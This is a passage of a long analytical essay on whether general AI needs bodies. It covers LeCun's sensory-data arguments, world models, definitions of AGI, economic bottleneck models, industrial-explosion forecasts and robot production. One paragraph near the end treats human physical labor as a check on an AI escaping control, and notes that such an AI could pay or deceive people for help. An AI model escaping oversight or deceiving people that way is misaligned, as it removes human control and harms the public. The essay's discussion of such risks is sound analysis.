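LeCun's revision was overdue, because a forum post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, had already pointed to an estimate of the optic nerve's capacity about ten times lower than his. But he concluded from both sets of numbers that training on text alone will never lead to humanlike intelligence. The fiftyfold lead disappeared without changing his conclusion, so his argument must depend mainly on the kind of data, not the amount.

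One objection is that each video frame looks almost exactly like the one before, so video contains far less useful information than its size in bytes suggests. LeCun answers that a system that learns by prediction needs this repetition, because it can only learn when one part of the data helps it predict another. He is right that data with no redundancy, such as random noise, teaches nothing. But this makes bytes a poor measure for both sides of his comparison. The sentence "unsupported objects fall" is a few dozen bytes, while a baby needs months of looking to learn the same thing. Fridman similarly said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that language is already highly compressed. LeCun replied that the world is far richer than anything language can express.

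AI models have also now trained on much more video than any child has seen. V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, trained on more than a million hours of internet video, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. That is over 60 times the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake. Dyna Robotics used up to a million hours for its own model. Neither model can match LeCun's favorite example, a ten-year-old who can clear a table the first time they are asked. Either children learn far more from each hour, or they get something that the video doesn't contain.

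Word counts give LeCun's argument some support. Frank (2023) estimated that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. LeCun's latest estimate of a language model's training text, 20 trillion words, is more than 300,000 times as many. Seeing and handling the things people talk about could plausibly explain how children learn language from so few words.

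### What blind people's intelligence shows

Children blind from birth receive essentially none of the 10^14 bytes in LeCun's comparison, yet they learn to speak and reason without great trouble, so sight doesn't explain the difference. A commenter on the forum post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argued that comparisons like LeCun's should include blind and deafblind people, whose intelligence counts against explanations based on abundant sensory data.

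Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one and in 1711 became the Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, a post Isaac Newton had held. Blind children also learn words for seeing. *Language and Experience* (1985), by the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, describes a blind three-year-old who had attached the word "look" to touch. When asked to "look up", she raised her hands, while sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads back.

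Blindness shows that general intelligence doesn't require sight, which weakens the argument about optic nerves. It doesn't show that a mind can develop with no senses at all, because blind children still hear, touch and explore, and LeCun suggested that touch may carry as much data as sight. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, is not an example of a mind without senses either. Chalmers noted that she could feel, smell and taste, and that she had not been deaf or blind from birth.

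Restricted movement seems to do little harm to intellectual development. Children with spinal muscular atrophy usually develop normal intelligence, even though many never stand or walk. But children are born with brains shaped by the evolution of moving animals, whereas a neural network starts from random numbers and may need experience that a child can do without. Human cases therefore can't settle the question for machines.

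### What can a system learn by watching?

A robot company would like to know how much of physical experience consists of seeing and how much of doing. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun distinguished two kinds of world model. An unconditional one predicts what will happen next from the current state of the world:

s(t+1) = f(s(t))

A conditional one also takes account of an action a that somebody might carry out:

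s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

Astronomers can manage without predicting the effects of their own actions, because they can't push the planets around, but a robot needs to make such predictions to plan. Ordinary video is a weak source for learning to do this because it doesn't record force and mostly shows people acting sensibly. A model that has only watched careful people hold wine glasses has little evidence about what happens when a gripper squeezes too hard.

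Babies seem to learn both by watching and by acting. At two months they can't move objects, but LeCun thinks they can already work out that the world has three dimensions, because near things shift more than distant ones when someone carries the baby around. They take longer to learn about gravity. If a toy car rolls off a platform and appears to float, a six-month-old barely reacts, while a ten-month-old stares. Between those ages, many babies throw their toys off the high chair and watch them fall. LeCun regards this as an experiment, though he thinks babies could also learn about gravity by observation alone.

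Video models have reproduced some of this. V-JEPA, an earlier model from LeCun's group at Meta, learned to predict the hidden parts of videos. Its prediction error jumped when it was shown a ball that vanished in midair, much as the baby stares at the floating car. This is evidence that passive video can teach some basic physics, but it doesn't show whether the model could use that physics to catch a ball.

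A 1963 experiment on kittens suggests that watching isn't quite enough. The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein placed pairs of kittens in a small carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Outside these sessions they lived in the dark. Later, the kittens that had walked put out their paws when lowered toward a table, and they avoided an apparent drop. The kittens that had been carried did neither, but they caught up after about two days of moving around freely.

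Like the robot models pretrained on human video, V-JEPA 2 needed only a little data on its own movements. After pretraining on a million hours of passive video, a version of the model learned to predict the results of actions from less than 62 hours of robot video. It could then plan how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in laboratories that had contributed none of its training data. These are among the easiest tasks for a robot arm, so the result doesn't show that 62 hours would be enough for work in a kitchen.

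### Video, world models and bodies

Critics of language models often take the same side in this debate but ask for different things. A lab can add video to its training without building an explicit world model. It can also build a world model without owning a robot, or test a robot's decisions in a simulator without building the robot.

LeCun argues that intelligence requires sensory data and a world model but not a body. He told Fridman that it needs grounding in some reality, which "could be simulated". He has also called language models "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and said that systems that can't predict the consequences of their actions may be dangerous (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

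AMI Labs takes the same approach. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put its first funding round at $1.03 billion. Its launch statement, in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), describes world models that learn from cameras and other sensors and ignore details they can't predict. If a camera pans across a room, for instance, a model may be able to predict another wall but not what the carpet looks like. LeCun expects the earliest uses to be in industry, such as controlling factories and engines, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*; an engine full of sensors is a physical system but isn't much like a body.

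Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and the founder of World Labs, sounds closer to Brooks. In her essay *From Words to Worlds* she called language models "wordsmiths in the dark", and in TMTPost's *Fei-Fei Li Lays Out Vision for Spatial Intelligence and Hybrid World Models* she described human thought as fundamentally embodied, depending on vision, action and interaction. World Labs' products are less physical than this suggests. *Atlas* (2026) presents a model, pretrained on text, images, video and 3D data, that generates and reconstructs scenes. Its aims include helping robots plan, creative work and simulation.

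The two founders also disagree about what a world model is. Li says it must be generative, meaning it can create consistent environments, and must also handle several kinds of input and predict how actions change a scene, The Decoder reported. LeCun said at ETH Zurich that world models should "definitely not" be generative, because trying to produce every detail wastes effort on things nobody could predict. Both companies are betting that text alone is not enough, and neither needs to build a robot for its bet to succeed.

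### What models without bodies have learned

Models trained only on text encode more about space than the phrase "wordsmiths in the dark" implies. Chalmers cited work by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, who found that language models represent colors and directions in much the same pattern as models that also learn from images. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave text-trained Llama 2 models the names of places and recorded the activity inside the networks. A linear formula could estimate each place's latitude and longitude from that activity. The models were not trained on map images, but people often write about which places are near each other.

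Vision has also added little to performance on written tests. Chalmers noted that versions of GPT-4 with and without vision scored about the same on law exams and similar tests. He argued that a sufficiently powerful text model should do as well as one with vision if everything in the images were described in words. This is plausible in principle, but people have described very few of their movements in words.

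Mathematics is at the other extreme, since people write nearly all of it down. In his 2024 lecture, LeCun listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models were not good for. Two years later an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a deep question about how fluids move, without any physical experience of water. By then LeCun was citing theorem proving as something that turns out not to be very hard for computers. That view is consistent with Moravec's paradox, but it is a large concession for anyone who had treated mathematics as a test of general intelligence.

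This result is better evidence against the need for a body than against the need for images, because frontier models now usually train on both text and images. The Claude models that got lost in office corridors could see, so a lack of images can't fully explain their spatial failures. More video, better memory, practice at moving around, or a better model of the same kind might have helped. An embodied theory predicts that these failures will persist until models learn by acting. If a future model with no robot training finds its way around an unfamiliar building, that will be strong evidence against the theory.

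### Do physical tasks count toward AGI?

No experiment can show whether a highly intelligent system that can't do physical tasks, such as washing dishes, counts as AGI. Several published definitions state or imply an answer.

OpenAI's charter, from 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It doesn't mention robots. Let s be the share of valuable work that requires a body, and q the share of the remaining work at which the system outperforms people. A system without a body meets the definition if

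(1 − s)q > 1/2

If 30% of valuable work is physical, a system without a body has to outperform humans at about 71% of the rest to qualify. If the physical share is 50% or more, no such system can qualify. The result also depends on whether "most" refers to wages, hours or the number of tasks, which the charter doesn't specify.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* measures cognitive tasks, including the ability to learn new skills. It says physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, also focuses on cognition. It proposes that AGI should match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities worth 10% each. The list includes vision and hearing but leaves out motor skills and touch, because the aim is to assess the mind and not the quality of its sensors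 and motors.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he described it as a system that has no body of its own but can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

Whether general intelligence needs a body depends on how it is defined. The forecasting site Metaculus runs separate questions on "weakly general" AI and general AI, and only the second requires robotic skill. One of that question's tests is to assemble a detailed model car from its parts.

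| Definition | Physical tasks | Does a lab need robotics to get there? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not mentioned, but much paid work is physical | Only if enough valuable work is physical |
| *Levels of AGI* | Not required | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Left out, though vision and hearing count | No |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Through existing machines | It needs access to machines, not its own robots |
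| Metaculus, general AI | Required | Yes |

LeCun rejects the term "general intelligence." He told Manyika that calling human-level AI "general" makes no sense because human intelligence is specialized, and even a cheap chess computer can beat people at chess. At ETH Zurich he defined intelligence as the ability to learn new tasks quickly, such as learning to drive in about 20 hours. By that standard, a robot that needs a million demonstrations to learn to fold laundry is not very intelligent, even if it ends up folding perfectly.

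The definitions fit the labs' strategies. Anthropic connects its models to other companies' machines, much as Amodei's description suggests. Google DeepMind's goal of "AGI in the physical world" makes sense if AGI doesn't require a body. But a company can just as easily choose a definition that suits what it already does, so the fit doesn't show that the definitions caused the strategies.

OpenAI's position is less clear because it presents robotics as progress toward AGI, yet Brockman has said that text models can get all the way there. Both statements can be true if the robots will run on those same models and OpenAI counts physical work as part of AGI. Otherwise, OpenAI has to justify its robots by the work they can do or the money they can bring in.

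## Can AI transform the economy without robots?

AI could probably make rich countries much richer without robots, but a shortage of physical labor would eventually slow growth. How soon depends on how well abundant cognitive work from AI can substitute for scarce physical labor, which nobody has measured. Forecasts in which industrial output doubles every year assume that machines take over the physical work too.

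### How much work is physical?

Early in the pandemic, Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home. These jobs pay better than average, so they account for 46% of wages. Dingel and Neiman classified occupations using surveys of working conditions, which show, for example, whether most people in a job work outdoors every day. The share of jobs that could be done from home was lower in poorer countries.

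The other 63% of jobs aren't all physical. A hotel receptionist has to be at the desk but rarely lifts or repairs anything. The method also treats each job as a whole, so the hours a nurse spends on records don't count as work that could happen at home. The 37% figure may also be too high, since Dingel and Neiman regard it as an upper bound, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*.

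Newer estimates divide jobs into tasks or hours. For Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett had GPT-4o classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and it labeled 34% of them as remote. But people could do all five of the most important tasks remotely in only 13% of occupations. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) estimated that 43.9% of tasks need a physical body.

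| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman | Jobs people can do entirely from home | 37% of jobs, 46% of wages |
| Epoch AI | Tasks people can do remotely | 34% of tasks |
| *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* | Tasks that need a body | 43.9% of tasks |
| McKinsey | Work that needs physical abilities | 35% of hours |

*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, is the source of the last figure. It also found that physical tasks fill more than half the working hours of about 40% of US workers. Together, the estimates suggest that 35% to 44% of American work is physical, while up to two-thirds of tasks require somebody to be there. Much of the difference is work with people, such as calming a patient or supervising a class, and a robot that can carry boxes wouldn't necessarily help with it.

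The physical share of work is probably smaller when measured by pay. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) scored how closely 16 robot capabilities match the abilities that 774 occupations require. Exposure was highest in construction, farming, transportation and production, and lower-wage jobs were more exposed. Airline pilots rank among the 20 most exposed occupations because the scores describe what a job demands, not what robots can do today.

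If 35% of valuable work is physical, a system without a body would have to outperform people at about 77% of the rest to meet OpenAI's definition of AGI. If 43.9% is physical, that threshold rises to about 89%.

### Why the slowest part sets the pace

If AI could draw up the plans for a house in a minute, the bricklayers, plumbers and roofers would still take months, so the family would move in only a little earlier. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They built on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones take up more of it. Farming, for example, is now only 1–2% of US output, because machines made food cheap and people wanted only so much more of it. Overall growth therefore depends increasingly on whatever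 is "essential and yet hard to improve".

A small model shows how strong this effect can be. Let C be the amount of cognitive work in the economy and P the amount of physical work, and give them equal weight. Economists often combine two inputs like this:

Y = (0.5 C^ρ + 0.5 P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of the other. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

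Y = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/P)

With C and P both at 1, output is also 1. Now let AI raise C to 100 while P stays the same:

Y = 1 / (0.005 + 0.5) = 1.98

Increasing the amount of thinking (C) from 1 to 100 almost doubles output from 1, and even an infinite amount would raise it only to 2. Doubling physical work (P) from 1 to 2 while C stays at 100 adds much more, raising output to 3.92.

The result depends almost entirely on σ.

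| Elasticity (σ) | Output when C rises from 1 to 100 | Output with unlimited C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |
| 10 | 47 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work is below 1, output has a ceiling that AI alone cannot raise. If it is 1 or above, there is no ceiling, and AI can transform the economy even without useful robots. People who agree about how capable AI will become can therefore disagree widely about growth because they assume different elasticities.

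The ceiling also depends on the share of work that AI can't do. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is one divided by that share. If AI can't do the 35% of work hours that McKinsey estimates are physical, output can rise to 2.9 times its present level. If AI can do only the tasks that Epoch AI counted as remote, the share is 66% and output can rise to only 1.5 times its present level. By the same arithmetic, better software alone may do little. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example that infinite software would make the United States only 2% richer, which is the formula's result if software accounts for 2% of the economy.

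People can raise the ceiling by changing jobs. Suppose AI takes over all remote work, 34% of the total, and half of the people who did it move to in-person jobs. The in-person workforce then grows by about a quarter, and the ceiling rises from 1.5 to 1.9. Epoch AI made the same assumption in its pessimistic case and found that US output would roughly double. That gain depends on former accountants and programmers becoming about as good at their new jobs as the people already doing them.

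Automating nearly everything doesn't necessarily remove the bottleneck either. Aghion and colleagues described an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so people eventually do almost none. In that economy, growth stays steady instead of exploding. Workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks they do are essential and everything else has become cheap.

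### What is known about the elasticity?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, used an elasticity of 0.3. They based this on studies of how easily capital can replace labor, which nearly always find values below 1. One review found an average of 0.3, while more recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti expect the elasticity between individual tasks to be even lower, because the studies also capture firms switching a task from people to machines.

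They also looked at what happened when computing became extremely cheap. Around 2000, about 4.3% of income in US private business went to computers. That share has since fallen to 3.0%, although there is vastly more computing power. If the elasticity were above 1, the share should have risen. This is good evidence about computers as tools, but weaker evidence about AI that can do a whole job, because a person still had to decide what to put in a spreadsheet.

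Barnett thinks the elasticity between remote and other work is far higher, possibly around 10. His main evidence is that about a third of US workers moved their work online during the pandemic, yet output fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Much of that fall may have come from people leaving the workforce. He also cites research on how easily employers can substitute skilled for unskilled workers. Most of those estimates lie between 1 and 3, and a correction for publication bias suggests a value near 4.

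The pandemic evidence doesn't show what Barnett needs it to show. Accountants did the same accounting from their kitchens, while nurses, truck drivers and warehouse workers mostly kept going to work. Nobody had to replace a nurse with more accounting. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* made a similar objection, that the tasks people moved online were the ones best suited to it, and added that government spending propped up output at the time. Dingel and Neiman had also warned against using their figures to estimate lost output. They expected jobs that people can do at home and jobs that they can't to depend on each other, according to CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home?*

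The comment's other objection is more troubling because better data wouldn't resolve it. Today's elasticity, however well measured, can't show what a hundredfold increase in cognitive work would do. Suppose an economy has two firms, one of accountants and one of bricklayers. Both need some remote work and some physical work, in almost fixed proportions, but customers readily switch between what the firms sell. When AI makes remote work cheap, customers buy more accounting, and the economy seems very flexible. Eventually the accountants also run short of people to maintain the building and deliver the equipment. In one version of this model, the elasticity starts above 10, as in Barnett's optimistic case, but output never exceeds 2.3 times its original level. In another version, which also starts near 10, output can rise fiftyfold.

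Barnett's pessimistic value of 0.5 isn't a safe minimum either. He took it from estimates of how readily people trade food for other goods, but research cited in the comment, on what industries buy from one another, found values much closer to zero. Low estimates, however, usually describe what firms do with the methods they already have. Given ten years and very cheap engineering, a construction company could redesign its houses to need far fewer hours of work on site. The elasticity is probably well below 1 at first and higher later, though no one knows how much higher.

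### Can growth still explode?

Some economists who stress bottlenecks still allow for explosive growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, US growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Growth explodes only after machines have taken over the last tasks that people still do.

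Their account of the past supports broad automation, including physical work. They estimate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines since 1950 but had never used them for new kinds of tasks, 87% of productivity growth (growth in output beyond what extra labor and capital explain) would not have happened. Most of the benefit has therefore come from extending machines to more tasks. If that pattern continues, an AI that keeps improving at office work but does no work in warehouses or on building sites will soon have delivered most of the economic benefit it can.

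*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to these weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones considered. The post argues that AI will be more general than earlier machines, so fewer tasks will hold it back. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) agrees with Jones, who expects AI to keep improving very rapidly but to have only a modest effect on growth in the medium term.

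The model holds P fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that AI increases the supply of physical work. For example, an AI could direct people through a headset or phone, so that somebody with little training can repair a boiler. If such help made physical workers 50% more productive, the formula's ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 2 to 3. Guidance helps most in jobs where mistakes and waiting take up much of the day, and least in jobs limited by physical speed, such as carrying bricks.

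AI could also speed up science, which might produce materials and methods that need less labor. But laboratories have bottlenecks too, because cells take time to grow and somebody has to build the equipment. Aghion and colleagues showed that bottlenecks can stall the production of ideas as well as goods. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applied this argument to hopes for a sudden transformation.

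The most important reply is that AI could design robots and then operate them. If P grows along with C, the ceiling disappears. This strengthens the case for waiting for better general models, unless dexterity depends on years of physical data.

### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, described how the physical economy might speed up after AI has automated cognitive work. They work with Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, and they expect three stages:

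1. AI directs human workers. People still do the physical work, but AI plans it, trains them and reorganizes factories around them. Davidson and Hadshar argued that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the human workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. With roughly today's physical technology, they estimated that this system could double about once a year.
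3. The machines become much smaller, ending with tiny devices that assemble things from molecules. These might copy themselves in days or weeks.

The first stage depends on a guess about how much better ordinary workers would become with excellent direction. One way to estimate this is to compare average workers with the best ones. In a discussion of the article, David Manheim objected that it assumed skill follows a bell curve, when a few workers may be many times better than average. If so, the gain could be larger than the estimate. But some of the best workers' advantage comes from strength, practice and touch, which an AI can't pass on by talking. A tenfold increase also needs far more materials and machinery, which take time to produce.

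The last stage is by far the most speculative. Its doubling time of days or weeks is based partly on biology, since small organisms can copy themselves that quickly, which shows that physics allows it. One commenter fairly asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible speed, since engineers might beat it. But insects grow from food that other organisms have already made, and nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw materials at any speed. Davidson and MacAskill discussed the case for weekly doubling, and the natural resources that could limit it, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

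There is more evidence on robot factories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government records of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. He treated robots and chips as products that replace workers, and calculated how fast the system could expand if it reinvested its output. In his model, output doubled roughly every year. The doubling time stayed well under two years when he allowed for construction delays. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed it, because they were a small part of the total.

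A simplified version of the calculation shows where the speed comes from. Suppose that a year's output, after repairs and replacements, is worth a fraction k of the machines and buildings that made it, and that the owners reinvest a share r. The time for the system to double is then about

T = ln 2 / (r × k)

To double in a year while reinvesting everything, an economy has to produce about 69% of its own value annually. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be useless without people to staff them. Robots remove that limit, so annual output can rise relative to the economy's value. Binder estimated that an economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

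An industrial explosion would require robots that can do nearly everything in mining, construction, machining and assembly, including repairing each other. OpenAI's plan to begin with robots that help build infrastructure is a very modest step in that direction.

Binder's calculation assumes that such robots are available. He argued that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, since jobs like mechanical engineering and animation already require it to reason about space and predict how objects move. But remote work rarely involves reacting to a slipping grip within a few hundredths of a second, and GPT-6 Astra was still poor at precise movements. Binder has a better answer to the objection that some tasks will be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before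 labor ran short again. This assumes that those workers could all learn to do the remaining task.

Growth would also be slower in the first few years than the headline figure suggests, because the economy has few autonomous robots and too few machine tools to make many more quickly. In Binder's simulations, total production took several years to double. Electricity generation took about four years to double and another two to double again.

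Binder measured physical output and did not convert it into GDP, whereas Jones and Tonetti forecast GDP growth. Both could be right, because factories might produce a hundred times as many goods while most spending shifted to services that people prefer humans to provide, such as teaching, singing and babysitting. GDP growth could then look fairly ordinary during an enormous industrial expansion. Physical output is the better measure for questions about military power or the number of robots.

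### How fast could robot production grow?

The economics of mass production are encouraging. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, put the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000 in early 2025, with perhaps 10,000 produced each year. He assumed that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar energy. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would bring the cost down to

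$100,000 × 0.8^10 ≈ $10,700

Yee and colleagues gave a higher starting price of $150,000 to $500,000 for advanced robots that are safe around people. Starting from $300,000, the same increase in production would lower the price to about $32,000, within the $20,000 to $50,000 range they think large-scale adoption requires. Binder calculated that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Repairs, supervision and slower work could make that several times longer, but the robot would still be a very good investment.

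The harder question is how quickly factories could reach such volumes. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. If that continued, output would reach about 75 million a year by 2031. They didn't trust the trend, though, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity.

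Reducers, the gearboxes between a motor and a joint, are the parts most likely to run short. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, and a reducer exchanges speed for force so that a small motor can lift a leg. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. If robot makers bought the world's entire current supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Highly dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Cameras, batteries and bearings are much less of a problem because other industries already use them in huge numbers.

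Reducers don't require the extreme precision of computer chips, so suppliers can expand production, but both they and the robot makers need factories to do so. A new plant takes six to nine months to build in China at best and usually more than two years in Western countries, though a carmaker could convert an existing plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

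Denain and Rivière also looked at how production had responded to sudden demand in the past. Before the Second World War, US production of fighter planes was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year, and during the war it grew by a factor of 2.8. They then imagined that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, with money no obstacle and ordinary people running the factories. For the end of 2030 they estimated these rates of humanoid production:

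| Humanoids per year | How likely |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer supply grows quickly and factories open on time |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well |

Suppose each robot works as fast as a person for 120 hours a week, three times as long as a full-time employee. Ten million robots could then do the work of 30 million people. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, and if 35% of their hours are physical, that amounts to 56 million full-time jobs. Two years of production at this rate would cover them if every robot went to America and could do every job. But billions of people worldwide do physical work, and replacing the labor of two billion at the same rate would take more than 60 years. Increasing production would shorten this a great deal, especially if the robots helped build the next factories.

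That possibility explains why some estimates are so much higher. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Todd's post, *How quickly could robots scale up?*, guessed that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Denain and Rivière deliberately left out superintelligent managers and robots that build robots. Even so, new gearbox factories would have to be built first, and a billion humanoids a year is 2,000 times what the current supply of reducers could support.

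Raw materials seem less likely to stop the expansion early on. Mining is only about 1% of output, according to Binder, so the economy could absorb much higher costs. Cheap oil would run out after output had grown several times over, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

Regulation could have a larger effect. A government can require safety tests, limit where robots work or refuse to approve new mines and power lines. Binder thinks such rules would delay the expansion but couldn't prevent it, because the profits would go to whichever country allowed it. Countries have given up large profits before, for example by restricting nuclear power, but none of them faced a rival whose industry was doubling every year.

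### Why adoption could be slow

Employers may not use robots even for jobs that robots can do. Yee and colleagues estimate that existing technology, including machines shown only in laboratories, could in theory automate 57% of US work hours, with software agents accounting for 44 percentage points and robots for 13. They expect adoption to be slow, possibly taking decades, and note that electricity took more than 30 years to spread. Short battery life also limits the use of humanoids, most of which run for only two to four hours on a charge.

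Sartor and colleagues cited similar gaps for AI that needs no hardware. In one study, language models could complete about half of the tasks open to them at least as well as an average person. In another, only 11% of S&P 500 companies had integrated AI deeply into their work. With robots, a company also has to pay for installation, programming and maintenance, which often matter more than the price of the machine. Anthropic likewise found that robots can seldom compete with people on cost.

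The lowest forecasts depend heavily on what AI can do already. Jones and Tonetti cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate of 0.7 points. Binder complained that a well-known estimate of about 1% over ten years in effect assumed AI would stay at its 2023 level. He is right that this makes it a poor guide to much more capable systems. But his comparison, in which AI workers spread through the economy like newly hired skilled employees, fits software much better than robots. A company can start using a software agent in an afternoon, while a factory that wants robot workers has to order them, make room for them and keep people for whatever the robots can't do.

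Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little from robots in the next few years, but a weaker reason to expect little in 20 years, particularly if general-purpose robots need less custom programming. Much of the historical delay came from the cost of redesigning workplaces around machines. A robot that could learn a job from a short demonstration would avoid some of that cost.

### When nobody needs human hands

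An economy that can run without workers would change who holds power. Governments have always needed people to pay taxes, staff factories and serve as soldiers, which gives citizens some influence even over rulers who don't care about them. Binder compared a fully automated country to a state that is funded by oil and can ignore its population. A dictator today has to worry about strikes and about whether the army will fire on a crowd, but with enough robots, neither would constrain him much.

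Power between countries could shift just as quickly. When output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production of everything, including weapons. Suppose one country produces a quarter of the world's goods and begins doubling its output annually while all others grow at 3%. After two years, it produces more than the rest combined. Davidson and MacAskill discussed whether a leading country could gain decisive power over the others this way, and whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in industrial expansion even if they had lost the race to AGI. Such governments can order construction with little regard for local objections.

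AI's dependence on human physical labor is also a safeguard against AI systems. An AI that tried to escape human control would still need people to run power stations, replace broken servers and make chips, and it would eventually shut down if they stopped working. A robot workforce that could maintain itself would remove this dependence. The safeguard is incomplete even now, since an AI could get people's help by paying or deceiving them, but it would have to keep a very large number of them cooperating for years.

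*A.I. and Our Economic Future* warns that weak links will delay the large gains from AI but may make the risks arrive sooner. Production needs every essential part to work, so an attacker only has to break one. For example, an AI may be able to shut down a power plant before it can assemble one.

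## Why do Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's companies invest in robots?

Google DeepMind wants its AI to understand the physical world, and it hopes to supply the software for robots that other companies build. Elon Musk wants to build the robots as well, and he expects them to become Tesla's main product. Both can draw on large companies with money, equipment and places to use robots, which makes robotics cheaper and more rewarding for them than for an independent lab. However, OpenAI also plans to build a humanoid, and it has no such parent company.

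### How Google's planner instructs its robot policy

The technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes two models that Google DeepMind developed from Gemini. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 plans, and Gemini Robotics 1.5, a VLA, moves the robot. The planner treats the VLA as a tool that it can call, much as it calls a web search. If someone asks the robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London, the work goes roughly like this:

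1. With the user's permission, the planner checks the travel itinerary and the weather forecast, and decides which clothes to pack.
2. It sends the VLA an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage".
3. The VLA divides this into actions of a few seconds each, starting with taking the jacket out of the wardrobe. It may also write itself smaller steps, such as moving the gripper to the left.
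4. The VLA turns these steps into robot movements.
5. The planner watches the camera images, judges whether the jacket is in the suitcase, and then sends the next instruction or tries again.

Writing out its steps improved the VLA's performance on long tasks and lets people see what the robot is about to do. In one trial, a water bottle slipped from a humanoid's right hand and landed near its left. The VLA's next written step was to pick it up with the left hand.

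Ordinary language also makes the two models easy to separate. Hansen and Xu (2026) say in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the newer planner, ER 2, can direct any company's VLA. In their demonstration, ER 2 used the existing software of Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, to fetch a popcorn snack. A robot maker can therefore buy Google's planner and keep its own policy.

Speed is a bigger problem for the VLA than for the planner. The first Gemini Robotics model, from March 2025, ran a large network in a data center and a small one on the robot. Each exchange between the two took about a quarter of a second and produced a batch of movements, which the robot carried out at 50 per second. Google DeepMind now also offers a smaller VLA that runs entirely on the robot, for places with a poor connection.

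### One model for several robot bodies

A software supplier can't afford to develop a new system from scratch for every customer's robot. Google DeepMind therefore trained Gemini Robotics 1.5 on recordings from three very different robots, together with text, images and video from the internet. ALOHA has two small arms with grippers, the Bi-arm Franka has two larger arms, and Apptronik's Apollo is a humanoid. The same model can control all three without further training for each.

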